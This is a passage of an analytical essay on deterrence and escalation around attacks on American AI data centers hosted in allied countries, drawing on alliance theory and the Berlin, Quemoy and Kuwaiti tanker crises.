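# Attacks on American AI Data Centers in Allied Countries: Escalation, Alliance Commitments and Deterrence

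## Why an attacker might strike the host instead of the patron

American companies run most of their AI data centers at home, but they are building more in the Persian Gulf, Japan and Europe. American promises to protect the host countries vary widely in strength. A state that wants to hurt American AI, or to hurt the United States through it, can hit a site in Virginia and expect an American attack in return, or hit one abroad and hope for a milder response. Iran did the latter in March 2026, when its drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East.

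Alliance scholars call the protecting state the patron, here the United States. The host is the country where an American-owned or American-used data center is located. "Compute" is shorthand for the chips and the data centers that house and power them.

### Why American compute stands abroad

Electricity is a large part of why companies build American AI data centers abroad. The biggest sites need gigawatts of power, each roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) also cites slow permits, shortages of equipment and skilled labor, and neighbors who object that data centers use water and electricity but bring few jobs. Some counties already have moratoriums on new construction, and legislators in some states are advancing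 statewide ones. The United States still gets power to new sites faster than most countries do, which limits the pressure to build abroad.

The Gulf states offer cheap energy, permissive siting rules and sovereign wealth to pay for the buildings. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centers there for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time and their development.

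Where a company builds also depends on the kind of work. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' queries, is faster when the machines are close to the users, so an American company has a reason to build near Tokyo or Frankfurt regardless of what power costs at home. Training a new model depends much less on location and can be done wherever energy and capital are plentiful. A training cluster in the Gulf could therefore hold a great deal of value in one place, and Brookings points out that losing just the cooling, transformers or generators can put a large cluster out of action. Reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not hold against repeated swarms of cheap drones.

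*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study of escalation, warned that a system becomes a tempting target when it looks very threatening to an adversary, is hard to defend and is within the adversary's reach. The warning was about satellites, but a large AI cluster a short missile flight from a hostile state fits the description at least as well.

### Promises to fight for another country

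Extended deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack on another country by threatening to respond on its behalf. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. He suggested the national border as a "very tentative" dividing line between threats that others already believe and threats that a government has to work to make believable.

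That work consists largely of giving up options, because a government is easier to believe when it has no comfortable way out of a fight. Schelling thought that deterrence usually fails because someone spots an option that the Americans neglected to close off. Washington has several such options when the target is an American data center abroad. It could treat the damage as a commercial loss, leave the reply to the host, or answer with sanctions, all of which would be hard to do after a missile strike on Virginia.

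Deterrence by punishment threatens harm after an attack, while deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to achieve its aim. *Horizontal Escalation* (Fitzsimmons 2019), a study of how NATO might deter Russia in the Baltic, explains that the United States has relied on punishment because denial requires strong forces at or near every point an enemy might attack, and American commitments span the world. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, however, unequal stakes can weaken deterrence by punishment. An attacker who cares a great deal about the outcome will tolerate more pain, and if it also believes that the other side cares little, it will doubt that the threat is serious. Placing a data center in a foreign country gives an attacker reason for that doubt.

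An attacker can make a response even less likely by keeping each attack small. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the Texas National Security Review, traces the phrase to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of inducing his rivals to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami." Schelling applied the idea to the superpowers and illustrated it with a child who is told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth a quarrel. The method works because every commitment has a threshold below which it does not apply, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. The attacker can probe, claim an accident if it meets resistance, and otherwise continue. A cut power line, an unexplained fire or a single small drone at a data center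 would all suit this method.

Schelling thought that salami tactics sometimes fail. The Soviet Union kept adding to its position in Cuba until the United States would tolerate no more. The Korean War, he suggested, may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response. A patron known for sometimes reacting when it does not have to makes attackers less likely to exploit loopholes in its commitments, much as a few randomly placed booby traps can substitute for a complete fence.

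### Widening a conflict, and Epstein's objection

In 1965 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn distinguished raising a conflict's intensity from widening its area. Later writers called these vertical and horizontal escalation, but they disagree about how to classify some cases. *Dangerous Thresholds* counts attacks on a new category of target as vertical escalation and reserves "horizontal" for a new place, whereas *Back to the Brink*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), extends "horizontal" to shifts in place, time and domain. The broader definition suits data centers better, because a missile strike on a commercial cloud site in a third country changes both the place and the kind of target.

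American planners themselves considered responding to an attack by striking elsewhere. After the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, they worried that they might be unable to stop a Soviet attack in the Gulf locally. Fitzsimmons describes a top secret 1980 Pentagon paper that examined ten ways of retaliating elsewhere, including strikes on Cuba and naval blockades. Walter Slocombe, a senior official, recognized that feasible options such as Cuba mattered too little to change Soviet behavior in Iran, while more consequential ones, such as a Chinese attack on the Soviet Union, could not be relied on.

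Joshua Epstein developed the criticism in a 1983 article for the journal *International Security*. According to Fitzsimmons, Epstein accepted that a strike elsewhere might punish the enemy, take a "hostage" for later bargaining, seize something in compensation, or draw off the enemy's forces and attention. But its power to coerce would depend on how much the Soviets valued the target. The easiest targets would probably matter little to them, and striking the most valuable ones carried the highest risk of further escalation. Choosing well between these extremes required knowing the Kremlin's priorities, which would be uncertain in peacetime and would shift once a war began. Epstein concluded that the strategy was neither clear nor credible.

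He was writing about American strikes on Soviet outposts, but his argument can also be used to judge whether an attacker should strike a patron's assets in a host country. If he is right, a foreign data center is either unimportant, so destroying it gains the attacker little, or important, so destroying it risks the war the attacker hoped to avoid. The attacker gains only if the patron values the site highly but will not fight for it. A data center on foreign soil could meet that condition, because its location weakens the patron's obligation to respond without making the chips any less useful.

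Iraq's experience in 1991 suggests that an attacker should not count on gaining from a strike on a country outside the fighting. Under steady bombing by the American-led coalition, Iraq fired ballistic missiles at Israel, which was not taking part in the war. *Dangerous Thresholds* classes this as a failed attempt to improve a bad position by escalating. Israel did not intervene, and the coalition refused to start its ground war early.

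### What an attacker might want

An attacker could destroy a data center in the host country for quite different reasons. One is to slow the patron's AI development. A rival that fears falling behind would want to destroy compute that is hard to replace, so it would target large training and research clusters and have little interest in sites that run models for customers. Its gain would depend on how much of America's frontier compute is abroad and how quickly the owners could move the work to other machines.

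A state whose quarrel is not about AI may still attack a data center to harm the United States, because data centers are expensive, hard to hide and perhaps within easy reach. Iran's 2026 strikes, which followed an American military operation against Iran, look more like this than like a move in a technological race. Epstein's objection is strongest in such cases, because damage to one company's property has to matter enough in Washington to change a policy to which the American government is already heavily committed, and it may only harden that policy.

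A third purpose is to separate the host from the patron, which scholars call a wedge strategy. The attacker wants the host's government, and every other government considering an American data center, to conclude that American compute attracts missiles and that American protection does not stop them. Schelling retells an ancient case in which Rome declined to defend its ally Saguntum, in Spain, and Hannibal destroyed the town. When Roman envoys later asked the Volciani, another people in Spain, to side with Rome against Carthage, an elder told them to look for allies where no one had heard of Saguntum.

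An attack could still divide the host from the patron even if the patron retaliated. If American aircraft struck back from the host's bases, the host might become a bigger target. Fitzsimmons cites a similar worry from the analyst Martin Zapfe, who thought the NATO battalions in the Baltic states could become a focus for local protests or a target for terrorists, giving Russia a way to undermine the alliance's unity.

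The three purposes can overlap in one attack, but they call for different defenses. Spare computing capacity elsewhere makes it harder for a rival to slow American AI, but it does not help a host whose power station has been hit.

### The sabotage ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The best-known case for attacking a rival's AI to slow it is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control and endanger everyone if it lost control, so no great power would wait for either result. Each would sabotage the other's project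 before it was finished and, knowing this, each would hold back its own. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an escalation ladder begins with espionage against a developer's communications, devices and buildings. The next rung is covert sabotage, which includes stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), quietly degrading training runs, and causing chips to fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants come next, followed by kinetic (physical) attacks on the same targets. The top rung is broader hostilities, with large-scale attacks on many data centers or threats to assets unconnected with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary, since hackers can do severe damage and leave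 few traces. They also see little hope in physical protection. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, they write, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build.

Hendrycks and colleagues' chapter on deterrence does not discuss data centers on an ally's soil, and some of its advice has different implications when a project and its owner are in different countries. They want large data centers built far from cities so that a strike would not endanger a population. Building in another country goes further, because it removes nearly all of the patron's own citizens from danger. That also removes one of a rival's reasons to hesitate before using missiles, and it leaves the host's citizens with the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side to remain able to disable the other's project, and they favor understandings against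 fortifying data centers. An American security guarantee for data centers in the Gulf would work against these aims, at least if the site housed a project meant to achieve dominance.

The main objection is that such a contest might not stay at the lower levels of escalation. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high in a world where states hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors a rival plan, an international halt to frontier AI, but their reasons do not depend on that plan. The arrangement is stable only while each side can clearly see and damage the other's projects, and either condition could lapse as the technology changes. They also ask whether an act of sabotage would lead to further escalation.

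Hendrycks and colleagues tried to address this danger in their original proposal. They recommended that governments spell out the escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommended that governments improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks, so that they do not need to use missiles, and use inspections to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary consumer services.

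This is a reasonable answer for two great powers that each keep their data centers at home, but it is weaker when the data centers are in a third country. The attacker may see a limited strike on an American project where the host sees an armed attack on its territory, and the patron may not have decided how to view it. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes escalation thresholds as existing in the minds of the people involved, who often cannot say where their own lie until the event. It also doubts that Washington could predict its own reaction to the destruction of American satellites. Inspections are more useful here. If they showed that a foreign site only served customers, a rival worried about superintelligence would have less reason to hit it, though this would not matter to an attacker trying to frighten the host.

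### The attacker's arithmetic

A short inequality brings these considerations together. Let B be the benefit that the attacker expects from a strike, p the chance that the patron retaliates, and C the cost to the attacker if it does, with B and C in the same units. The expected cost of retaliation is p × C, so the strike pays if

B > p × C

What counts is the attacker's own estimate of p, whatever the patron privately intends. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

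| | Site in the patron's homeland | Site on a host's soil |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, B | 10 | 4 |
| Chance of retaliation, p | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Cost of retaliation, C | 50 | 50 |
| Expected cost, p × C | 45 | 2.5 |
| Net result, B − p × C | −35 | +1.5 |
| Value of p at which the strike stops paying, B/C | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The homeland site is worth more than twice as much to the attacker as the hosted one, but it is still a much worse target. Striking the hosted site is only barely worthwhile, however, and is no longer worthwhile once p reaches 0.08. Because the hosted site has a low value, a modest credible threat is enough to protect it. The patron has to raise the attacker's estimate of p from one in twenty to about one in twelve, but it does not have to convince anyone that it would defend a data center in the Gulf as it would defend Virginia.

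A modest probability of punishment deters the strike only if the punishment is large, and a threat to impose a cost of 50 in return for a building worth 4 may be hard to believe. Schelling observed that tanks sent against rioters can lack credibility because they threaten too much. If the patron would realistically do no more than destroy something of moderate value, so that C is 10, the strike pays until p reaches 0.4, and a vague hint of displeasure would no longer deter it.

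B can also change. If the owner keeps enough spare capacity to halve the damage, B falls to 2, and the strike loses on average even at the original 5 percent chance of retaliation. This is deterrence by denial. A rise in B is more worrying. If a rival believes that the site is about to produce a decisive superintelligence, B might be 60, and with C at 50 even certain retaliation would not deter it. The reassuring result for low-value targets therefore does not apply to a host that holds the patron's most important training run.

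An attacker using a wedge strategy may benefit only if the patron does not respond. The condition for attacking then becomes B × (1 − p) > p × C, and the break-even chance of a response is B/(B + C). With C at 50, the break-even chance falls only slightly, from 0.08 to 0.074. With C at 10, it falls from 0.4 to about 0.29, so a visible but limited response is a stronger deterrent to an attacker who wants to discredit the patron than to one who wants the chips destroyed.

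The same calculation applies to salami tactics. Splitting one strike into four equal parts, with C unchanged, leaves the total benefit the same, so it helps the attacker only if the chance of retaliation for each part falls below 0.0125, a quarter of the original 0.05. The attacker is betting that it falls much further than that because each act is too small to trigger the commitment.

The host may also respond, with its own air force or by cutting trade that the attacker values. If q is the chance that the host responds and H is the loss its response would inflict on the attacker, the strike is worthwhile only if B > p × C + q × H. In the example, a host with a 30 percent chance of inflicting a loss of 5 adds 1.5 to the attacker's expected losses. This eliminates the attacker's entire margin without any change in the US commitment. A host that would rather blame the United States than retaliate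 does not change the margin.

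## Berlin and the Taiwan Strait: testing commitments to exposed outposts

Between 1948 and 1961 the Soviet Union and China put pressure on places that the United States had some obligation to protect but little ability to defend locally. West Berlin lay about a hundred miles inside the Soviet-occupied part of Germany. Quemoy and Matsu, island groups that the Chinese Nationalist government on Taiwan held, were within artillery range of the communist mainland. In each crisis the challenger had to estimate p, the probability that Washington would fight, and it chose moves that it hoped would keep p low.

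### Two crises over Berlin

After the Second World War the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied part of Germany and a sector of Berlin. In June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, which Moscow saw as a step toward a separate West German state. The Soviets then blocked the road, rail and canal links to West Berlin, where about two million people lived. According to IMOA's *What the Berlin Airlift Can Teach Us About the South China Sea*, Stalin calculated that he could force concessions without a war because he knew the Western allies were unwilling to fight their way through the blockade.

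Soviet troops enforced the blockade without entering the Western sectors or attacking the garrisons there, so the Americans had to decide whether to start the violence. To reopen the road, they would have had to send an armed convoy. If the Soviets blew up a bridge or parked tanks across the highway, the convoy would have had to fire first or turn around. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted to send a convoy, but President Truman refused.

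The airlift left Stalin to decide whether to escalate. The Western powers had a written agreement with Moscow on three air corridors into the city, and they filled these with unarmed transports carrying food and coal. Soviet pilots flew dangerously close to the transports, but only shooting them down would have stopped the supplies. The airlift also worked as deterrence by denial. Once the aircraft could supply the city through a winter, Stalin could no longer expect the blockade to achieve anything, and a Western embargo on trade with the Soviet zone was also doing damage. He lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons probably contributed to his caution, though it had not kept him from starting the crisis.

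In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), a standard collection of cases, the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke judged that the blockade had created a firm American commitment to West Berlin. They thought occasional Soviet probes over the next ten years only strengthened it.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reopened the question in November 1958. He gave the Western powers six months to agree to make West Berlin a demilitarized "free city." Otherwise, he would hand control of the access routes to East Germany. He was threatening to change who stood at the checkpoints, but he avoided closing the routes himself. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was flexible and somewhat conciliatory in response, as George and Smoke tell it, and the challenge gave way to months of notes and talks. The Kremlin agreed to postpone the main issues to a summit in 1960. When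 the summit collapsed, the Kremlin waited for a new American president.

By the summer of 1961, when Khrushchev renewed his deadline with President Kennedy, the flight of refugees through West Berlin was threatening the East German state. On August 13 East Germany closed the border between the two halves of the city and began to build the wall. Its troops stayed on their own side and left the Western garrisons and their supply routes alone. Kennedy sent a battle group of about 1,500 soldiers down the highway to West Berlin to show that the road was open, but he did not try to knock down the barrier. Khrushchev dropped his deadline in October. Each side kept what it cared about most, with the Western powers still in West Berlin and the East German state no longer losing refugees through the city, but East Berliners could no longer leave freely.

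### The offshore islands

The Nationalists fled to Taiwan in 1949, during the Chinese civil war, but they kept garrisons on Quemoy, Matsu and other islands close to the mainland and more than a hundred miles from Taiwan. In September 1954 the communist government in Beijing began to shell Quemoy. At that point the United States had no treaty obligation to defend even Taiwan.

Washington signed a mutual defense treaty with the Nationalists in December 1954. On the Nationalist side, the treaty covered Taiwan and the Pescadores, a nearby island group, and the two governments could extend it to other territories by agreement. Washington deliberately avoided mentioning Quemoy and Matsu. Naming them would have obliged the United States to fight a major war for islands of little military value and given the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, a way to start that war himself. Openly excluding them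 would have signaled to Beijing that it could take them.

Beijing tested the gap in the American commitment in January 1955, when its forces captured Yijiangshan, a small Nationalist-held island well north of Quemoy. Congress then passed the Formosa Resolution (Formosa was the usual Western name for Taiwan), which authorized President Eisenhower to use force to protect Taiwan and the Pescadores, as well as related positions in friendly hands if he judged their protection necessary to Taiwan's defense. Whether an attack on Quemoy would mean war therefore depended on whether the president considered it part of an attack on Taiwan. Chinese leaders could not tell from the resolution what he would decide, and Eisenhower may not have known himself.

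The arrangement let Eisenhower treat the islands differently. In February 1955 the American navy helped the Nationalists evacuate the Dachen Islands, which were exposed after the loss of Yijiangshan, and Beijing occupied them. In March he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against military targets in a war. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, offered talks in April, and the shelling died down. Beijing had gained some minor islands, but during the crisis the United States had signed a treaty with Taiwan.

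China bombarded Quemoy again in August 1958, heavily enough to cut off the island's supplies. By then Chiang had stationed roughly 100,000 men, about a third of his army, on the offshore islands, so losing the islands might have brought down his government. He had made a minor position important by stationing so many troops there, and Eisenhower resented the pressure this created.

The American response resembled the Berlin airlift. Warships escorted Nationalist supply vessels to within three miles of Quemoy and stopped there. Chinese gunners could hit the Nationalists on the beach, but they would have had to fire on Americans to break up the convoys farther out. They did not fire on the American ships, and Mao Zedong had ordered his troops to avoid attacking American forces directly, according to an essay posted by Vandenbroeck. With supplies getting through, Beijing announced a pause in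 October and then shelled only on alternate days, a ritual that lasted until 1979.

American policy toward Taiwan has remained ambiguous. For *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan*, Kavanagh (2025) surveyed 51 experts, who disagreed about whether the United States would send troops if China invaded but did not attack American bases. She took the disagreement as a sign that the policy was working.

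### Advancing without attacking

*Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* classifies challengers' methods by what they believe about the defender's commitment. A challenger that thinks there is no commitment may attempt a fait accompli, taking what it wants before the defender can change its mind. If the commitment is unclear, the challenger can use a limited probe, an action small enough to stop or reverse once it knows the response. If it believes the commitment is real but has a weak point, it can apply controlled pressure. The Berlin blockade fits this last category, since Stalin could see that the Americans meant to stay in the city and doubted only that they would shoot to keep the roads open. The bombardments of Quemoy look more like limited probes, because the Americans had left their commitment there undefined.

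The political scientist Dan Altman puts less weight on whether threats are believed. His 2018 article "Advancing Without Attacking" describes crises as contests of maneuver, in which each side looks for gaps and gray areas in the other's red lines and takes as much as it can without openly firing on the other side. The established view, as a review from ISSF summarizes it, is that states signal resolve, often by courting disaster, to make their threats credible. On Altman's account, Stalin needed a way to put pressure on Berlin that no American threat covered, and did not need to prove that he was more willing to fight than Truman. Truman needed a way to feed the city that no Soviet threat covered.

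A fait accompli fits the same logic when the defender can undo it only by force. *Salami Tactics* defines the term as a deliberate change to the status quo, made without the adversary's prior consent, that forces the adversary to accept the new situation or try to reverse it. The Berlin Wall fits this definition. War on the Rocks also reports Altman's finding that states trying to acquire territory have done better with military faits accomplis than with coercion.

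The two approaches lead to different advice. If crises depend on doubts about resolve, a clearer promise should help. But Altman warns in slides for NSI (2018), a research firm, that a clear declaratory policy "is no panacea." A government may credibly deter a full-scale attack and still fail to deter a quick, limited seizure of territory. For example, a promise to defend Taiwan did not protect Yijiangshan, and it would have been hard to believe if it had covered every islet.

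### The Berlin garrison as a tripwire

Schelling thought that the soldiers in West Berlin made the American commitment to defend the city believable. A tripwire force is too small to stop an attack or slow it much, but an attacker cannot get past it without killing the patron's soldiers. He asked what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied troops, could do there, and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He argued that their deaths would guarantee that the fight could not stop there, because the pride and reputation of the United States were at stake. A president who could have argued his way around a treaty would find it much harder not to respond after American soldiers had been killed.

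Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that the deaths of tripwire troops would force a government to act. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not demand a wider war, and the United States eventually withdrew its troops. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. Reiter and Poast grant that a desire for revenge often exists, but argue that leaders can stir it up or let it fade.

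They also object that an attacker that expects intervention may still go ahead if it thinks it can win before help arrives and then hold a stronger position. They support this with Soviet records on Korea. When Kim Il Sung asked for permission to invade the South in March 1949, Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, and put the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans were left. In April 1950 Stalin approved an invasion on the understanding that it would be over in days, before the Americans had "time to come to their senses."

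Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal alone caused the war, but they argue against the common explanation that Secretary of State Dean Acheson invited it with a speech in January 1950 that seemed to place South Korea outside the American defense perimeter. Soviet and Chinese officials privately called the speech a "smokescreen," and Stalin rightly continued to worry about American intervention. The United States entered the war even though few of its soldiers had been in the invaders' path, so the lack of a substantial tripwire did not keep it out. The larger force in 1949 had offered a real chance of preventing a quick victory.

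Berlin itself is harder to interpret. Reiter and Poast report that Soviet and East German archives contain no plan, even a contingency plan, to invade West Berlin in 1948, the 1950s or 1961. On their account, the garrison therefore had no attack to deter. This seriously weakens the claim that soldiers ready to die held back the Red Army, but it does not fully refute Schelling, because invasion plans could also be missing if the garrison had made invasion seem pointless. Warsaw Pact officials in 1961 did discuss how the West would react to a closed border, and they chose an action that did not touch the Western troops.

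American leaders seem to have disliked having no choice about going to war. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, they saw that the deaths of soldiers on the access routes might draw them into an unwanted war, and they took steps to make such deaths less likely. This suggests they thought a tripwire might work, at least on themselves.

### What surveys find

Public opinion is the part of the theory that researchers can test directly. In *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (Good Authority, 2018), Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave described an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Each participant compared five pairs of imaginary invasions. The researchers randomly varied 15 features of the invasions, including whether American troops were in the victim's country. The table gives the approximate change in support for intervention, in percentage points.

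| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops present | No troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of American troops present | No troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand American military casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
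| More than 10,000 expected | Several hundred | −17 |

A small force had as much effect as a large one, as Schelling would have predicted, but both effects were small. The troops in these scenarios were nearby and had not come under attack, so the experiment left out the deaths that are supposed to build support for escalation. Musgrave and Ward studied such deaths in a working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Attacks on deployed troops raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern looked more like a demand for revenge than concern for reputation. Their published article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), concludes that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

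A different survey found the public more willing to fight, with or without deaths. The essay that Vandenbroeck posted describes a poll that asked 2,000 ordinary Americans and 700 former policymakers to imagine a Chinese attack on an American aircraft carrier near an ally's coast. A counterstrike had 51 percent support when no sailors died and 57 percent when 250 did, so most of the support came from the attack on the warship itself. Only 36 percent of the general public called revenge a very important reason, and supporters of a strike were much more likely than opponents to say that America's reputation required force. The two groups of researchers disagree about motive, but both found that deaths add only a little support.

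There is still evidence that stationing troops abroad can deter attacks. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, examined data since the Second World War and found that deterrence improved as a larger share of American capabilities was based on an ally's own soil, and failed more often as a larger share was based nearby but outside it. The result fits both Schelling's view that presence shows commitment and Reiter and Poast's view that capable forces on the spot disrupt an attacker's plans. It may also arise because Washington puts troops where it already cares most. Slack defends small forces in a dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), arguing that nationalism makes it hard for the defender to back down once they are in place. Altman, in the NSI slides, says tripwires are often the best tool against a fait accompli and cites West Berlin, but he adds that sending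 one can be a provocation and that allied troops may not be enough.

The survey results may matter more when an attacker has less to gain. An attacker hoping to conquer South Korea would hardly be deterred by a slight rise in the chance of American intervention. In the earlier illustration of a strike on a hosted data center, raising that chance from 5 to 8 percent was enough to make the strike unprofitable. Three points of public support do not translate directly into a three-point increase in the probability that a president will act, but even a weak effect could matter for a target of modest value.

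### From a besieged city to a data center

Challengers in all four crises tried hard to keep their forces from shooting at Americans. An attacker planning to hit a data center abroad would have the same reason to avoid hitting nearby American bases. The closest precedent is the 1958 bombardment of Quemoy, when China heavily shelled an American ally's territory but spared the American ships offshore. Unlike that bombardment, a strike on an American-owned data center would hit American property directly. It may still kill no Americans, because a data center needs few staff and many of them may be local.

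A missile strike settles who fires first, a question the Berlin blockade left open. Stalin could close a road and wait, then reopen it at any time with nothing destroyed. The airlift was a peaceful response that he could stop only by shooting. The patron has no equivalent response to a missile strike, because the attacker has already fired. The attacker also cannot offer to restore the damaged chips in exchange for a concession, and can only promise not to strike again. It can spread a bombardment over time, as Beijing did by shelling on alternate days, but every round is still an open act of force.

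Slower methods would resemble the blockade much more closely. A hostile neighbor could interfere with a data center's fuel, cables or deliveries of replacement parts, leaving the host or the United States to decide whether to use force to restore them. The equivalent of the airlift would be moving the computing work to another site by a route the attacker could block only by escalating.

A patron also has less to defend in a data center than it had in West Berlin. The city had two million inhabitants who could not be replaced, and its surrender would have weakened every other ally's trust in American promises. A data center can be rebuilt, and its work can resume elsewhere. This weakens the pressure to retaliate, but the attacker has also taken nothing it can keep. Reiter and Poast see an advantage in a fait accompli because a conquered position makes a counterattack harder. An attacker that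 destroys a building from a distance gains no such advantage, and the patron does not have to send an army to drive anyone out. The patron would lose far fewer lives in a limited reprisal than in the wars in Ward and Musgrave's scenarios, and expected casualties and the odds of success influenced their respondents most.

Chiang made Quemoy, a marginal island, vital to Washington by filling it with troops. A host government that wants a firmer American commitment has a similar motive to attract as much important compute as it can. An attack can also strengthen a commitment. The blockade hardened the American commitment to West Berlin, and the shelling of 1954 helped produce a treaty with Taiwan. An attacker that strikes a data center to expose a weak American promise may therefore lead Washington to strengthen it.

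Eisenhower's ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait would be easy to copy badly. It was credible because Congress had authorized him in advance to fight and a fleet was close enough to do it. If a government is ambiguous only because it has never decided whether its promises cover an American data center, an attacker has much less reason to fear a response.

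## Kuwaiti tankers under the American flag, 1987–88

Eisenhower never made clear in public whether the American commitment covered Quemoy. Thirty years later Kuwait, which had no defense treaty with the United States, obtained a more definite commitment for part of its merchant fleet by registering eleven oil tankers in the United States. The US Navy began to escort them through the Persian Gulf as American ships.

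### How Kuwait got the flag

In 1984, four years into its war with Iran, Iraq began to attack tankers carrying Iranian oil. Iraq exported its own oil by pipeline through Turkey and Saudi Arabia, so Iran could not do the same and instead fired on neutral ships serving the Arab states that supported Iraq. From September 1986 Iran singled out Kuwait, which gave Iraq money and let Iraqi cargo through its port. According to the Heritage Foundation's *High Stakes for the U.S. in the Persian Gulf*, 26 of the next 35 ships Iran attacked were sailing to or from Kuwait.

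According to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's *A Report to the Congress on Security Arrangements in the Persian Gulf* (1987), Kuwait's state tanker company asked the US Coast Guard in December 1986 what it needed to do to register ships under the American flag, and officials treated the request as routine. In January, Kuwait asked whether the US Navy would protect the ships once they were registered. It also told Washington that Moscow had already agreed to protect Kuwaiti tankers under the Soviet flag or to charter Soviet tankers to Kuwait. Kuwait was considering placing six tankers under the American flag and five under the Soviet flag. On March 7, 1987, the United States offered to protect all eleven.

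Kuwait accepted, but it still chartered three Soviet tankers. In *U.S. Policy in the Persian Gulf and Kuwaiti Reflagging*, Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost (1987) told senators that Kuwait wanted to keep its foreign policy balanced and to involve as many permanent members of the UN Security Council as it could. He said the American decision had two purposes, to help Kuwait resist Iranian intimidation and to limit Soviet influence in the Gulf. Kuwait had no treaty to invoke, but it could turn to the Soviet Union instead of the United States.

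To fly the American flag, the ships had to belong to an American citizen, or to a company whose chief executive, chairman and most directors were American, so Kuwait transferred them to a firm called Chesapeake Shipping. Each ship needed an American captain and a Coast Guard inspection, although the Pentagon waived some equipment rules for a year. The other sailors could be foreigners as long as the ship stayed out of American ports. In exchange, Washington could direct the tankers' movements, make sure they carried no war supplies, requisition them in a crisis and refuse to let them leave the register. Weinberger argued that these rules created the "genuine link" that international law requires between a ship and its flag.

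### The debate in Congress

On May 17, 1987, before any Kuwaiti tanker had switched to the American flag, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. Iraq said the pilot had made a mistake, and the American government agreed. The Stark was not escorting Kuwaiti ships, but its losses made the plan to reflag them look much more dangerous. Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Affirms Plan to Put Its Flag on Kuwait's Ships* that the idea might still make sense but needed a fresh examination.

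Part of the dispute was about who could decide. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into places where hostilities are clearly imminent, and the report starts a time limit on the deployment. The administration maintained escorting tankers did not meet this test. Weinberger rated the risk to the warships as low and the risk of protecting the tankers as moderate. Armacost thought Iran would be foolhardy to attack ships that had American captains and carried no war supplies. Many members of Congress disliked the plan, but they did not unite behind an alternative, and the plan went ahead.

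Weinberger wrote that protecting the eleven ships was not "part of an open-ended unilateral American commitment" to defend all neutral shipping in the Gulf.

### From the Bridgeton to Praying Mantis

On July 24, during the first escorted voyage, the reflagged supertanker Bridgeton hit a mine near Iran's Farsi Island. Nobody was hurt. The damaged tanker continued to Kuwait, and the warships followed behind it to avoid other mines. Officials doubted that anyone but Iran had laid the mine, but the White House said it was not considering retaliation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Reflagged Tanker Crippled by Mine; No U.S. Response*. The navy had no minesweepers in the Gulf, and it suspended the escorts until it could get protection against mines.

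On September 21 American helicopters caught an Iranian vessel, the Iran Ajr, laying mines at night and fired on it. A boarding party found nine more mines on deck and a logbook that recorded earlier minefields. On October 8 American helicopters fought three armed Iranian boats. Iran vowed revenge, and its missiles hit two tankers off Kuwait, the Sungari on October 15 and the Sea Isle City on October 16.

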